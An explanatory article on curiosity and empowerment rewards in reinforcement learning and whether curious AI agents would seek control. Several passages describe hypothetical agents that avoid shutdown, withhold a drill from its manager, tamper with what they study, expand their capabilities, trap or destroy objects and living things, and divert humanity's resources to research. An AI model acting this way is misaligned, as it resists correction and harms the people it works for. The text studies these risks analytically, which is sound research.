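# Can an AI agent be made curious without being rewarded for gaining control?

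## What is curiosity in an artificial agent, and how does it differ from seeking control?

In artificial intelligence research, a curious agent is a program that chooses actions because it expects to learn from them. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s, mostly in games and simulated robots. In related work, researchers have built agents that seek control, which means they prefer situations where their actions can make a difference. The two behaviours overlap because an experiment is a way of both finding something out and changing something.

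Both lines of work belong to reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error. An agent here is anything that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the standard loop, in which the agent starts in some state of its environment, acts, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with a discount, a fixed factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay.

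Engineers usually reward an agent for success at a particular task, such as scoring points in a game. This works badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores only when it finds an object or gets out of a room. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never does either, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. One remedy is a curiosity reward, which the program computes from what the agent learns or fails to predict rather than from its success at the task.

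The agent stores what it learns in its world model, which predicts what will happen, including the results of each possible action. The agent can use these predictions to practise actions before taking them. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) train exploring agents' policies on imagined sequences of 15 steps, with imagined curiosity rewards. The agents then use these policies to gather real experience, which improves the model.

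### Four rewards for learning

Write s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for the state that follows.

Prediction error is the simplest curiosity reward. It equals −log₂ p(s′ | s, a), where p is the probability that the world model gave to what then happened. An outcome that the model rated at one half earns 1 bit, and an outcome of which it was certain earns nothing. (Many programs use the squared distance between the predicted and the observed state instead.)

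Novelty is measured by how often the agent has visited a state, not by its predictions. A common form is 1/√N(s′), where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited state s′, or an estimate of that number when the environment is too large for states to repeat exactly.

Learning progress is how much better the model predicts an outcome after learning from it than before, measured as log₂ p_new(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p_old(s′ | s, a). The agent gets no reward for pure noise, because no amount of learning improves the model's predictions of it.

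Information gain requires an agent with explicit beliefs, meaning a probability for each hypothesis about some unknown θ. The agent's uncertainty about θ is the entropy H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The expected information gain from an observation s′ is the expected fall in that entropy, H(θ) − H(θ | s′). This is the mutual information between θ and s′, written I(θ; s′).

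Whether the expected information gains run out depends on what θ stands for. It may be a fixed law of the environment, such as how a machine is wired, or a current state, such as which room a person is in. If the agent's initial uncertainty about the laws is finite, its total expected gains about them can't exceed that amount, but a state that keeps changing creates new uncertainty indefinitely.

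Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat information gain about fixed laws as the ideal and measure other rewards against it. They prove that prediction error, on average, equals information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the laws perfectly. Because of this randomness, an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a screen of static. However, computing information gain exactly is infeasible in most rich environments.

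### Empowerment, a measure of control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general measure of how much an agent can do. It uses mutual information again, now between the agent's actions A and its later observations S′:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The maximum runs over every probability distribution over the available actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could bring about and detect, whatever it actually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach. For example, an agent that can step north, south, east or west on an open grid has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Counting sequences of several actions extends the measure further into the future. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence that it can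 perceive, which Salge and colleagues equate with death.

Empowerment differs from curiosity because an agent can have high empowerment while knowing little about its environment. That position is perfectly satisfactory by the empowerment measure but unsatisfactory by any measure of learning.

Empowerment is usually defined in terms of the agent's own sensors, so it can differ from power over the world. An agent that can only turn a camera to one of four different views has 2 bits of empowerment, even though it cannot move anything in the room. An agent can also affect the world without gaining empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on such measures, describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so the pushing adds no empowerment.

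Whether empowerment measures influence over the world depends on which variables count as S′. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the early work let the sensors report the entire state of the world, in which case empowerment does measure that influence. This version is close to leverage, the ability to bring about many different future states of the world on purpose, whereas the camera agent has empowerment without leverage.

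### A box with a button

A small example illustrates both quantities. A closed box has a door and a button. The button either opens the door for one step or does nothing, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. The agent can see the door but does not know the wiring, which is a fixed law.

Suppose an agent has a button that is equally likely to open a door or do nothing. Its uncertainty about the wiring is 1 bit. The first press removes all of that uncertainty, whether or not the door opens, so the information gain is 1 bit for the first press and zero for later ones. Empowerment depends instead on how many outcomes the agent can choose between. If the button works, the agent can open the door or leave it shut, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit for as long as the button works. If the button is a dud, only one outcome is possible and empowerment is zero throughout.

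These are the figures for a working button:

| Quantity | 1st press | 2nd press | 100th press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the wiring | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty of the open door, 1/√N | 1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

After a single press, an agent trained on information gain and one trained on empowerment both know how to open the door, so both have some leverage. If somebody carries the box away, the information-gain agent loses no reward, because it had nothing more to learn from the box. The empowerment agent loses 1 bit of reward at every step from then on, so it has a reason to hold on to the box. Whether a curious agent can be made safe in this respect depends on separating having leverage from being rewarded for it. Knowledge tends to bring leverage whatever the reward,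 so a designer can at most hope to stop the reward from depending on leverage.

The empty box in this example makes the information-gain agent look better than it otherwise would. If there were something worth studying behind the door, a working button would also be a means of earning the curiosity reward. The agent would then have an instrumental incentive to keep the button, meaning a reason to pursue something only because it helps obtain reward.

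Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that rewards for empowerment and information gain favor different choices in a slightly larger machine. It has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first step commits it for good to one of two options, called inspection and play. If it picks inspection, it finds out whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but its display stays dark from then on. If it picks play, the display keeps working and the agent can press buttons to set the digit shown there, but it learns nothing in advance about the alarm. Every policy that maximizes empowerment chooses play, which gives 1 bit whenever the display is live, or half a bit per step on average. If later rewards count for even slightly less than earlier ones, every policy that maximizes information gain chooses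 inspection. Without this discount, the information reward totals two bits for every policy, because waiting eventually reduces the average uncertainty to zero, so it no longer favors inspection.

People show a similar divergence over time. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports that among the adults and children it studied, information gain per episode fell as the easy observations ran out, while empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. This pattern in the players' behavior does not show what they were trying to achieve.

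Rewarding control does not seem to be the better way to build a world model either. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in simulated bodies, a robot arm and a game of gathering and crafting. Rewards based on prediction and uncertainty did best as a group. Rewards for producing distinguishable outcomes, which include empowerment, did markedly worse when the agents had to work from images. The researchers suspect that methods for estimating mutual information work poorly on images, so the weaker results may be due to poor estimates rather than to control as a goal.

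### Are language-model agents curious?

Most of the agents now in wide use are large language models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. They run experiments, read the results and try again, which looks like curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a November paper whose authors include the curiosity pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, argue that it is not. They set five conditions:

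1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting features of its own output.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode, the current bounded stretch of interaction, because of what the agent observes in it.
3. The agent selects actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.
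5. The agent itself decides what to investigate.

The first four define a curious agent working on a given subject. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody supplies the subject.

Their main reason for the negative verdict is that observations do not change the language model in such an agent. A language model in use is a fixed function from a text to probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Raising the randomness, generating many answers and keeping the best, searching over lines of reasoning and fetching documents all change the input or how the output is sampled, but not the function. Given a new material to study, an agent of this kind proposes varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, whereas a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

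The paper then applies its conditions to existing systems. Some training methods labeled "curiosity" reward a model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, which fails the first condition. Reflexion and Voyager, two agents that store lessons or reusable code from earlier attempts, never score a prediction about the environment, so expected learning cannot guide what they do next. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve, which automate parts of research, work on problems that people have framed for them, so they fail the fifth condition.

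One objection is that language models do learn within a context, since their predictions improve as they see more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions and base their argument on the third and fourth. The third is more convincing, because an agent that chooses its actions to complete a task, and learns along the way, is not acting in order to learn. The fourth seems closer to a stipulation, because an agent that chose the most informative experiment at every step of one very long context would be hard to distinguish from a curious one until the context ran out.

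Elmoznino and colleagues have built part of an agent that is curious without being rewarded for gaining control. They trained policies to maximise the learning progress of a frozen sequence model, and the policies explored well in three settings, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In all three, one trial does not affect the conditions of the next. They also prove that in environments where an action changes the state that the next action starts from, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions matches information gain in every case.

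There is also behavioural evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. In AppWorld, a test of everyday digital chores, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation offering the full solution in 97.54% of runs and used it in 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs and opened it in 37–50%. But these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason raised its rate of opening the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. An agent might also ignore a file marked as the solution because its training discouraged cheating.

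A few systems come near the standard. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them as it observes, and favours actions whose results they predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting the first four conditions. SENSEI learns a world model and seeks out situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. AutoDiscovery searches over hypotheses and is rewarded according to how far each experiment on real data shifts a language model's beliefs. Where a system's workings are hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. On this account, most language-model agents today are rewarded for tasks, not for learning itself, and the side effects of a curiosity reward are currently a concern mainly for systems like these three.

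## Why would an agent rewarded only for knowledge seek control?

An agent rewarded only for learning can favour control for two reasons. Control may help it learn, because instruments, energy, access and continued operation let it find out more. It may also use control to change what it is studying into something that earns a higher score.

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for information gain about the rock under a building site. It starts with 256 equally likely layouts, or 8 bits of uncertainty. Surface samples would resolve 3 of those bits, but the other 5 require a drill. The robot therefore has an instrumental incentive to get the drill, keep it charged, enter the fenced-off corner of the site and still be running tomorrow, although its designer rewarded none of these directly. If the site manager wants the drill back at noon, the robot could lose up to 5 bits of reward by handing it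 over.

An agent can also earn reward by tampering with what it is learning about. Suppose it is rewarded for information gain about the order of a pack of cards, which is a current state rather than a fixed law. Looking through a well-shuffled pack yields log₂ 52!, or about 226 bits, and a second look yields nothing. But the agent can shuffle the pack and look again as often as it likes, earning another 226 bits each time. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would instead sort the pack and leave it that way.

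In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", a device it can program to replace what its sensors report. Once an agent rewarded for correct predictions considers it likely enough that the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops making errors. A knowledge-seeking agent, which earns more reward as it rules out more hypotheses about its environment, has no lasting use for the box because signals it wrote itself don't help it rule out any.

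The same knowledge-seeking agent does try to survive. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent has to prevent such changes to keep choosing informative actions. They argue that this still doesn't make survival its only goal, since staying intact brings no reward unless the agent also encounters something it did not expect. These arguments concern ideal agents and are not full proofs, but they show that a reward that resists another problem can still lead an agent to protect itself.

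Learning about many things also requires general-purpose leverage, such as energy, money and freedom of movement, while tampering may require control over just one pack of cards. Tampering can still lead an agent to seek general-purpose leverage, because the agent has a reason to protect its source of easy reward. The prediction-seeking agent would lose that reward if somebody altered its code, so it too has a reason to stay as it is.

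### The general argument that agents seek power

The idea that a curious agent would want control in order to learn is a special case of a broader claim that control helps with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom called an intermediate goal convergent if reaching it makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

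Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function here assigns a fixed number to every state.

A fork in a road shows how the proof works. Going left leads to a dead end, A. Going right leads to a junction where the agent can settle in either B or C. Suppose the three places have different rewards and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and A gets the largest in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. More generally, for any assignment that makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right the best choice. Right is therefore optimal in at least as many of the possible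 arrangements as left. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect an average reward of 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. In this sense, going right gives the agent more power.

Shutdown resembles the dead end, because a machine that is off stays in one state while a running machine can reach many. Turner and colleagues prove that for most rearrangements of any reward function, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids such a state if it could settle in at least two other places. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to run into a ghost right away, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved it.

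The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad argued in 2024 that such results give little support to the broad claim about power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in that claim. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. In his framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, and it can have any preferences over outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries. A position confers more power when that set is larger.

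If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. Tarsney observes that a surviving agent can usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least the lotteries that death does. The same is true of free information, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

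Most real choices are not nested like this, but open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which one a random agent would prefer. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent will value the power to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome poor will value the power to make its one favourite more likely, so the two may choose opposite branches. He concludes that the argument is most predictive when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, and much less so in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

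### Does the argument cover a reward that shrinks?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't directly apply to curiosity rewards. In those theorems, a state gives the same reward on every visit, but a curious agent may get 1 bit of reward the first time it presses an unfamiliar button and nothing the second time. Including the agent's beliefs in the state fixes this, because "door open, wiring unknown" and "door open, wiring known" become different states. But the theorems also require a finite number of states, and there are generally infinitely many possible beliefs.

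A more basic difficulty is that the theorems count reward functions, and a curiosity reward is one particular function. Although most rearrangements of a reward favour the path with more options, this one may not. If the reward is information gain about fixed laws, the result about shutdown doesn't settle whether the agent would avoid being shut down, because every policy has the same long-run average reward, including one that shuts the agent down on the first day. An agent that starts with 8 bits of uncertainty can expect to gain at most 0.000008 bits per step on average over a million steps, and this average tends to zero as time goes on.

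Tarsney doesn't discuss curiosity, but it fits his framework better. If an outcome includes what the agent knows at the end, then a preference for gaining more information is a preference over outcomes like any other. The argument about survival then holds without assuming random goals. An agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing, so staying on can't be worse for learning than being off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent expects to learn anything. The same is true of keeping the drill, provided the agent gives up nothing by keeping it. A curious agent therefore has an incentive to keep a source of control as long as it expects to learn more from it.

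For the geological robot, that incentive can't exceed the number of bits it has left to learn, which is 8 at the start, 1 after it has learned 7, and zero once it knows the layout. By contrast, consider an agent that earns 1 unit of reward at every step for keeping a lamp lit, with later rewards discounted by 1% per step. Survival is worth 100 units to this agent today and will still be worth 100 units in a year, because it earns the same reward for keeping the lamp lit no matter how long it has already done so.

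So a reward for learning fixed laws does make for a weaker attachment to control, and one that ends. It would be a mistake to take too much comfort from this, for two reasons. An agent that maximises its reward compares options, and a hundredth of a bit decides the matter if nothing stands on the other side. The shrinking helps only when some cost or competing reward is there to outweigh what is left. Moreover, 8 bits is a tiny amount of ignorance. An agent rewarded for learning about biology or human society would not run out within any period that matters to its operators, and an agent rewarded for information about a changing state need never run out at all. (How far ahead the agent looks matters as well, since a drill that takes a week to obtain has no value to an agent that counts only today's rewards.)

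The shrinking can even push the agent to leave its surroundings. Once it has learned all it can from the surface samples, the drill is its only remaining source of reward, so it has more reason to move on than it did when it arrived.

### A research programme that welcomes the pressure

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft from February, treats this outward push as a merit. He proposes building agents around learning progress, and notes that what an agent can learn depends on its senses, means of acting, memory and computing power. When one of these limits further progress, the agent should prefer to expand it if that doesn't take too many resources, which Csaky calls a pressure for "capability expansion". He adds that an agent aware of its own limits might be most curious about what would happen if they were lifted, since that future is harder to predict than anything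 within its present reach. The agent would then have reason to be curious about greater capability itself, as well as to use it as a tool.

The proposed reward is learning progress minus four weighted costs, for taking in observations, for acting, for computing and for maintaining memory. Csaky derives several hypotheses from it, and two of them bear on control:

- Whatever increases learning progress also tends to increase useful control, and the other way round, across a substantial range of tasks but not in all of them.
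- An agent that can spend resources on better sensors, actuators and communication will do so until the costs outweigh the gains.

These are predictions so far. The draft describes a first experiment, in a small grid world with hidden parts where looking, acting and deliberating each carry a penalty, but reports no results. It also lists findings that would count against the hypotheses, such as agents that predict better without controlling more, or that never acquire better sensors when doing so would clearly be worthwhile. Csaky concedes that prediction, empowerment and success at tasks commonly diverge.

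The four costs are the kind of counterweight a shrinking reward needs, and they should stop the agent from expanding without limit. But they cover only what the agent itself uses. If it takes over somebody else's camera, the formula includes the energy and processing this takes, but not the owner's loss. Csaky wants the gains to go to a combined system of people and tools, but the reward doesn't include that aim, which appears only in the prose. He also wants these agents to operate in physical reality rather than in a sandbox, which would give them more opportunities to expand.

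### Are learning and control one thing in people?

If learning about causes and gaining control were the same activity, no choice of reward could separate them. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They start from a widely held account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent with an accurate causal model knows which actions have which effects, so they argue that acquiring such a model must increase the agent's empowerment. Conversely, an agent that seeks empowerment looks for actions with reliable and varied effects, and so discovers causal relations.

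In the first experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had three slots of different sizes. One machine always produced the same size of star, regardless of the slot. Another produced a star that matched the size of the slot. The third produced stars of random sizes. Participants then had to make new things, choosing a machine and a slot each time.

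On the machine that matched sizes, 81% of the adults and 46% of the children chose the extra-small slot when asked for an extra-small star, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When asked for hats of given sizes, adults picked a suitable slot 87% of the time and children 56%. Both groups also applied the rule to brightness when they had to make light bulbs.

A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled size and varied brightness at random, and the other did the reverse. Most participants chose the right machine for the task. When the goal was to make things bigger, for example, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults kept the machine that controlled size. People evidently notice which features they can control and use that knowledge with new objects.

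These tasks don't reveal what the participants found rewarding. Someone told to make a small hat will choose the machine that reliably makes small hats, whether they value control, knowledge or pleasing the experimenter. The participants' choice of one machine to keep, at the end of the first experiment, is more informative. For work, 75% of adults and 49% of children kept the machine that was both varied and controllable. For play, 59% and 31% did, and both groups chose the random machine more often. The children's choices for play were split about evenly among the three machines. If control were the common reward behind exploration, we would expect it to matter most in play, where nobody has set a target.

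Another problem with the experiments is that the machine that offered the most control was also the only one with a varied pattern to learn. A machine that produced stars in a pattern people could learn but not influence, such as small, medium, large, small, medium, large, whichever slot they used, could have shown which motive they had. A person motivated by learning would find it worth watching for a while, but a person motivated by control would not.

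The older infant research that Yiu and colleagues review is better evidence of a reward for control. When experimenters in the 1970s tied a ribbon from a three-month-old's foot to a mobile, the baby kicked to make it move. Infants in similar studies seemed to enjoy having control. They kept up their actions while only glancing at the result, and they smiled and cooed when the effect depended on what they did but not when it occurred by itself. A 2023 study found that babies alternated between kicking and lying still, but this is weaker evidence because anyone testing whether the kicking made a difference would do the same.

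Knowledge and control are also less tightly linked than the word "must" suggests. In the example of the box with a button, an agent that presses a dud gains 1 bit of knowledge, but its empowerment is zero before and after. People learned that the moon causes the tides without gaining any power over either. Yiu and colleagues answer that the relation still counts as causal because moving the moon would change the tides. That is true, but nobody can move the moon, so knowing this gives nobody control over the tides. Their evidence supports the claim that learners gain knowledge and control together in the many cases where they can act on what they study, but it doesn't establish that a reward for knowledge is also a reward for control.

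Experiments with information that has no practical use suggest that knowledge and control are separate rewards. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, 2009), thirsty monkeys chose between two targets before each drink of water. One target brought a symbol showing whether the drink would be large or small, and the other brought a meaningless symbol. The choice didn't affect the drink, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative target, and dopamine neurons that respond to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. In later work, monkeys gave up some water for advance information. Bennett and colleagues (2016) found that people would pay from their winnings to learn a lottery result early, though they couldn't change it.

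An animal's brain can therefore value information that gives it no control over the outcome. The monkeys may have valued the pleasure of early good news or relief from waiting, rather than knowledge itself. The information also concerned only the size of the next drink, not how anything works. The monkeys had no opportunity to increase their influence over the water, so the experiments don't show what they would have done with one. Nor do they show that a learner rewarded only for information wouldn't seek control.

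### Would a maximally curious AI protect humanity?

Elon Musk made the best-known proposal to make an AI safe by making it curious. In July 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that his new company, xAI, would seek to "understand the universe". Musk said around the same time that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI would favour humanity because people are "much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

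Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might learn what it could about flourishing and move on to another subject. In these cases, the AI would use control as a means of research. He also described a case of tampering, in which an AI trained to explore might instead acquire the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. The surest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system.

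Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the central objection in a footnote to his post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He writes that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same point to Musk's plan. It argues that an AI that valued truth above everything else would divert the resources that sustain free and healthy people to finding more truths.

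This objection identifies the weak step in Musk's argument. Earth being more interesting than Mars matters only if the alternative to a populated Earth is another Mars. An agent with great leverage could instead rearrange the same matter into whatever would teach it most, which might be laboratories, simulations or telescopes. Soares and Yudkowsky give no estimate to show that these would teach it more than a populated Earth. For an AI of modest abilities they probably wouldn't, since it would depend on people to run its instruments and supply most of its data. The objection is stronger when the agent has more leverage, which is the situation in which Musk hoped curiosity would protect us.

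A better argument for Musk's side than the one he gave is that a good observer avoids disturbing what it observes, and human societies keep producing events that nobody has seen before. An agent rewarded for learning how people live when left alone could not learn that by caging them. But this argument depends on the condition "when left alone", which ordinary curiosity rewards don't include. An agent rewarded for information gain about a changing state gets the same reward for a bit learned about a society as for a bit learned about a shuffled pack of cards.

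Soares's post mainly addresses a different confusion, between behaving curiously and valuing knowledge for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, develops the point. An AI with some other goal can estimate how useful information would be and investigate when it is worth the effort, and even an AI that began with a drive for curiosity might replace it with this more efficient calculation. Such an AI would explore energetically while it had something useful to learn, but that wouldn't show that it found people interesting. This fits Tarsney's result that free information helps with nearly any goal.

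Musk has since repeated the idea. Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* summarises a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in which Musk named those three values and warned that forcing an AI to accept falsehoods could make it "go insane". This version adds beauty to the list but doesn't answer the objection about efficiency. Musk's view may have changed more by the time of a 2026 interview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, took him to be no longer very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's summary, not Musk's own wording, but if it is accurate, Musk has given up the part of the proposal that was supposed to make curiosity safe for people.

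## Which curiosity rewards lead an agent to interfere with what it studies?

An agent that studies something can watch it, ignore it or change it, and curiosity rewards differ in which of these they favour. Suppose a ball jumps at random between the two halves of a court, landing in either half with equal probability at every step, and the agent already knows this. The agent can watch the ball, face a blank wall, or pin the ball down for good and watch it there. These are the long-run rewards per step, in bits:

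| What the reward pays for | Watch the ball | Face the wall | Pin the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising observations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable observations | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the current state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty about the current state | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A stable set of believed states | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Information about fixed laws | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pinning the ball is the only way to get the full reward for stability, which compares the agent's present belief with the average of its beliefs so far. An agent that watches the ball always knows where it is, but its belief keeps changing, so the agent loses a bit per step. With a reward for predictable observations, facing the wall works as well as pinning the ball and is probably easier. With a reward for certainty, watching the ball works as well as pinning it, but only because there is one ball. If there were two balls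 in different rooms, an agent that watched one would always be uncertain about the other, so it would do better to pin both.

If an agent can't affect how uncertain it is before a single look, the most informative look is also the one that leaves it most certain about the current state, so rewarding information and rewarding certainty lead to the same choice. Over many steps, the two rewards favor different behavior. An agent rewarded for information can get more reward by making itself uncertain again, like the agent that reshuffles its cards. If it pinned the ball, it would have nothing more to learn and its reward would stop.

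If the ball is lying still when the agent arrives, the rewards for surprise and for information about the current state encourage the agent to kick it about. The reward for stability is already at its maximum, so it gives the agent no reason to touch the ball. An agent therefore tends to leave things alone when they already provide what it is rewarded for. This makes it hard to say whether any of these rewards will lead to interference unless we know what the agent will study.

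The rewards for fixed laws are zero because the agent already knows the laws. If it had not known what pinning does, its first attempt would have earned some reward.

### Watching, freezing and hiding

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested most of these rewards in three simulated environments where things move on their own and the agent sees only part of the scene at a time.

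- TwoRoom is a grid with an empty room and a busy one. In the larger version, the busy room holds five moving particles and the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It can "tag" a particle within view, which stops the particle permanently.
- OneRoomCapture3D is a large room with a bouncing box, seen through the agent's own camera. The agent can freeze the box when close to it, or block its path by standing nearby.
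- DefendTheCenter comes from the shooting game Doom. The agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach, and it can only turn left, turn right or shoot.

The agent's world model turns the images it has seen into a belief q about the current state. Before each new image arrives, the model also predicts that state, giving a distribution p. The agent keeps a running average, q̄, of its beliefs during the episode. The rewards compare these three distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

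| Reward | Formula | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(q) | Knowing the current state |
| Information gain | D(q ‖ p) | Learning about the current state |
| Niche creation | Σ q log q̄ | Staying within a few known states |
| IC2 | −D(q ‖ q̄) | Beliefs that match the episode's average |

IC2, the paper's main proposal, adds the entropy of the current belief to niche creation as a bonus for exploring. In the ball example, this bonus exactly offsets what an agent loses by facing the wall, so the formula alone doesn't rule out permanent ignorance, though the trained agents did not remain ignorant.

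Rhinehart and colleagues also tried an empowerment reward, random actions, the sum of niche creation and information gain, and an earlier method that rewards predictable observations. They evaluated each method after 5 million steps of experience, with 50 runs for each of three random seeds.

The information-gain agent sought out the moving objects and kept them in view, but seldom tagged, trapped or shot them. In Doom it turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it. A nearby monster fills much of the image and moves unpredictably, so every frame gives new information about its position. When the agent shot one, the next image was easy to predict and the reward fell. In the room with the box, freezing the box likewise kept the information reward low for the rest of the episode.

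The agents rewarded for stable beliefs did interfere. The IC2 agent walked up to the box and froze it, and in Doom it kept turning in one direction and reliably shot the monsters it met. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned quickly left and right over the area it had just cleared, the closest the game allowed to standing still. The certainty agent behaved similarly but killed fewer monsters.

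With the information reward added to niche creation, the agent trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that a captive box that could still move continued to provide the information reward. In Doom, the same combination mostly led the agent to watch, much as information gain alone did. A designer who added an information reward to make a controlling agent gentler could therefore get an agent that traps its subjects but keeps them moving.

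The agent rewarded for predictable observations often hid. In TwoRoom, it went to the empty room and left the particles moving. Researchers call this the dark-room problem, because an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can satisfy its reward by finding a place where nothing happens. Hiding keeps the agent from interfering only when it has somewhere to hide. In the original version of this method, the agent received the full state of the environment and couldn't avoid observing changes, so the same reward gave it an incentive to control their sources.

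The empowerment agent didn't control the objects either. It only looked at the particles and the box somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. Empowerment here measured the agent's influence over its own images, which it could vary just by turning or moving, so it didn't need to control the objects.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with niche-based rewards in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, because each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. They also warn that an agent around living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more. The paper's opening illustration shows a milder case, in which the agent builds a fence around a goat so that it always knows where the goat is.

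The information-gain agent's restraint is encouraging, but the experiment was an easy test. The agent could earn its reward just by watching, because everything worth watching moved by itself. The available interventions also mostly made things quieter. No environment contained a resting object that the agent could stir up, an instrument that would have let it see more, or a person who might end the episode early. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent with this reward may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, because it can gain information while becoming less certain.

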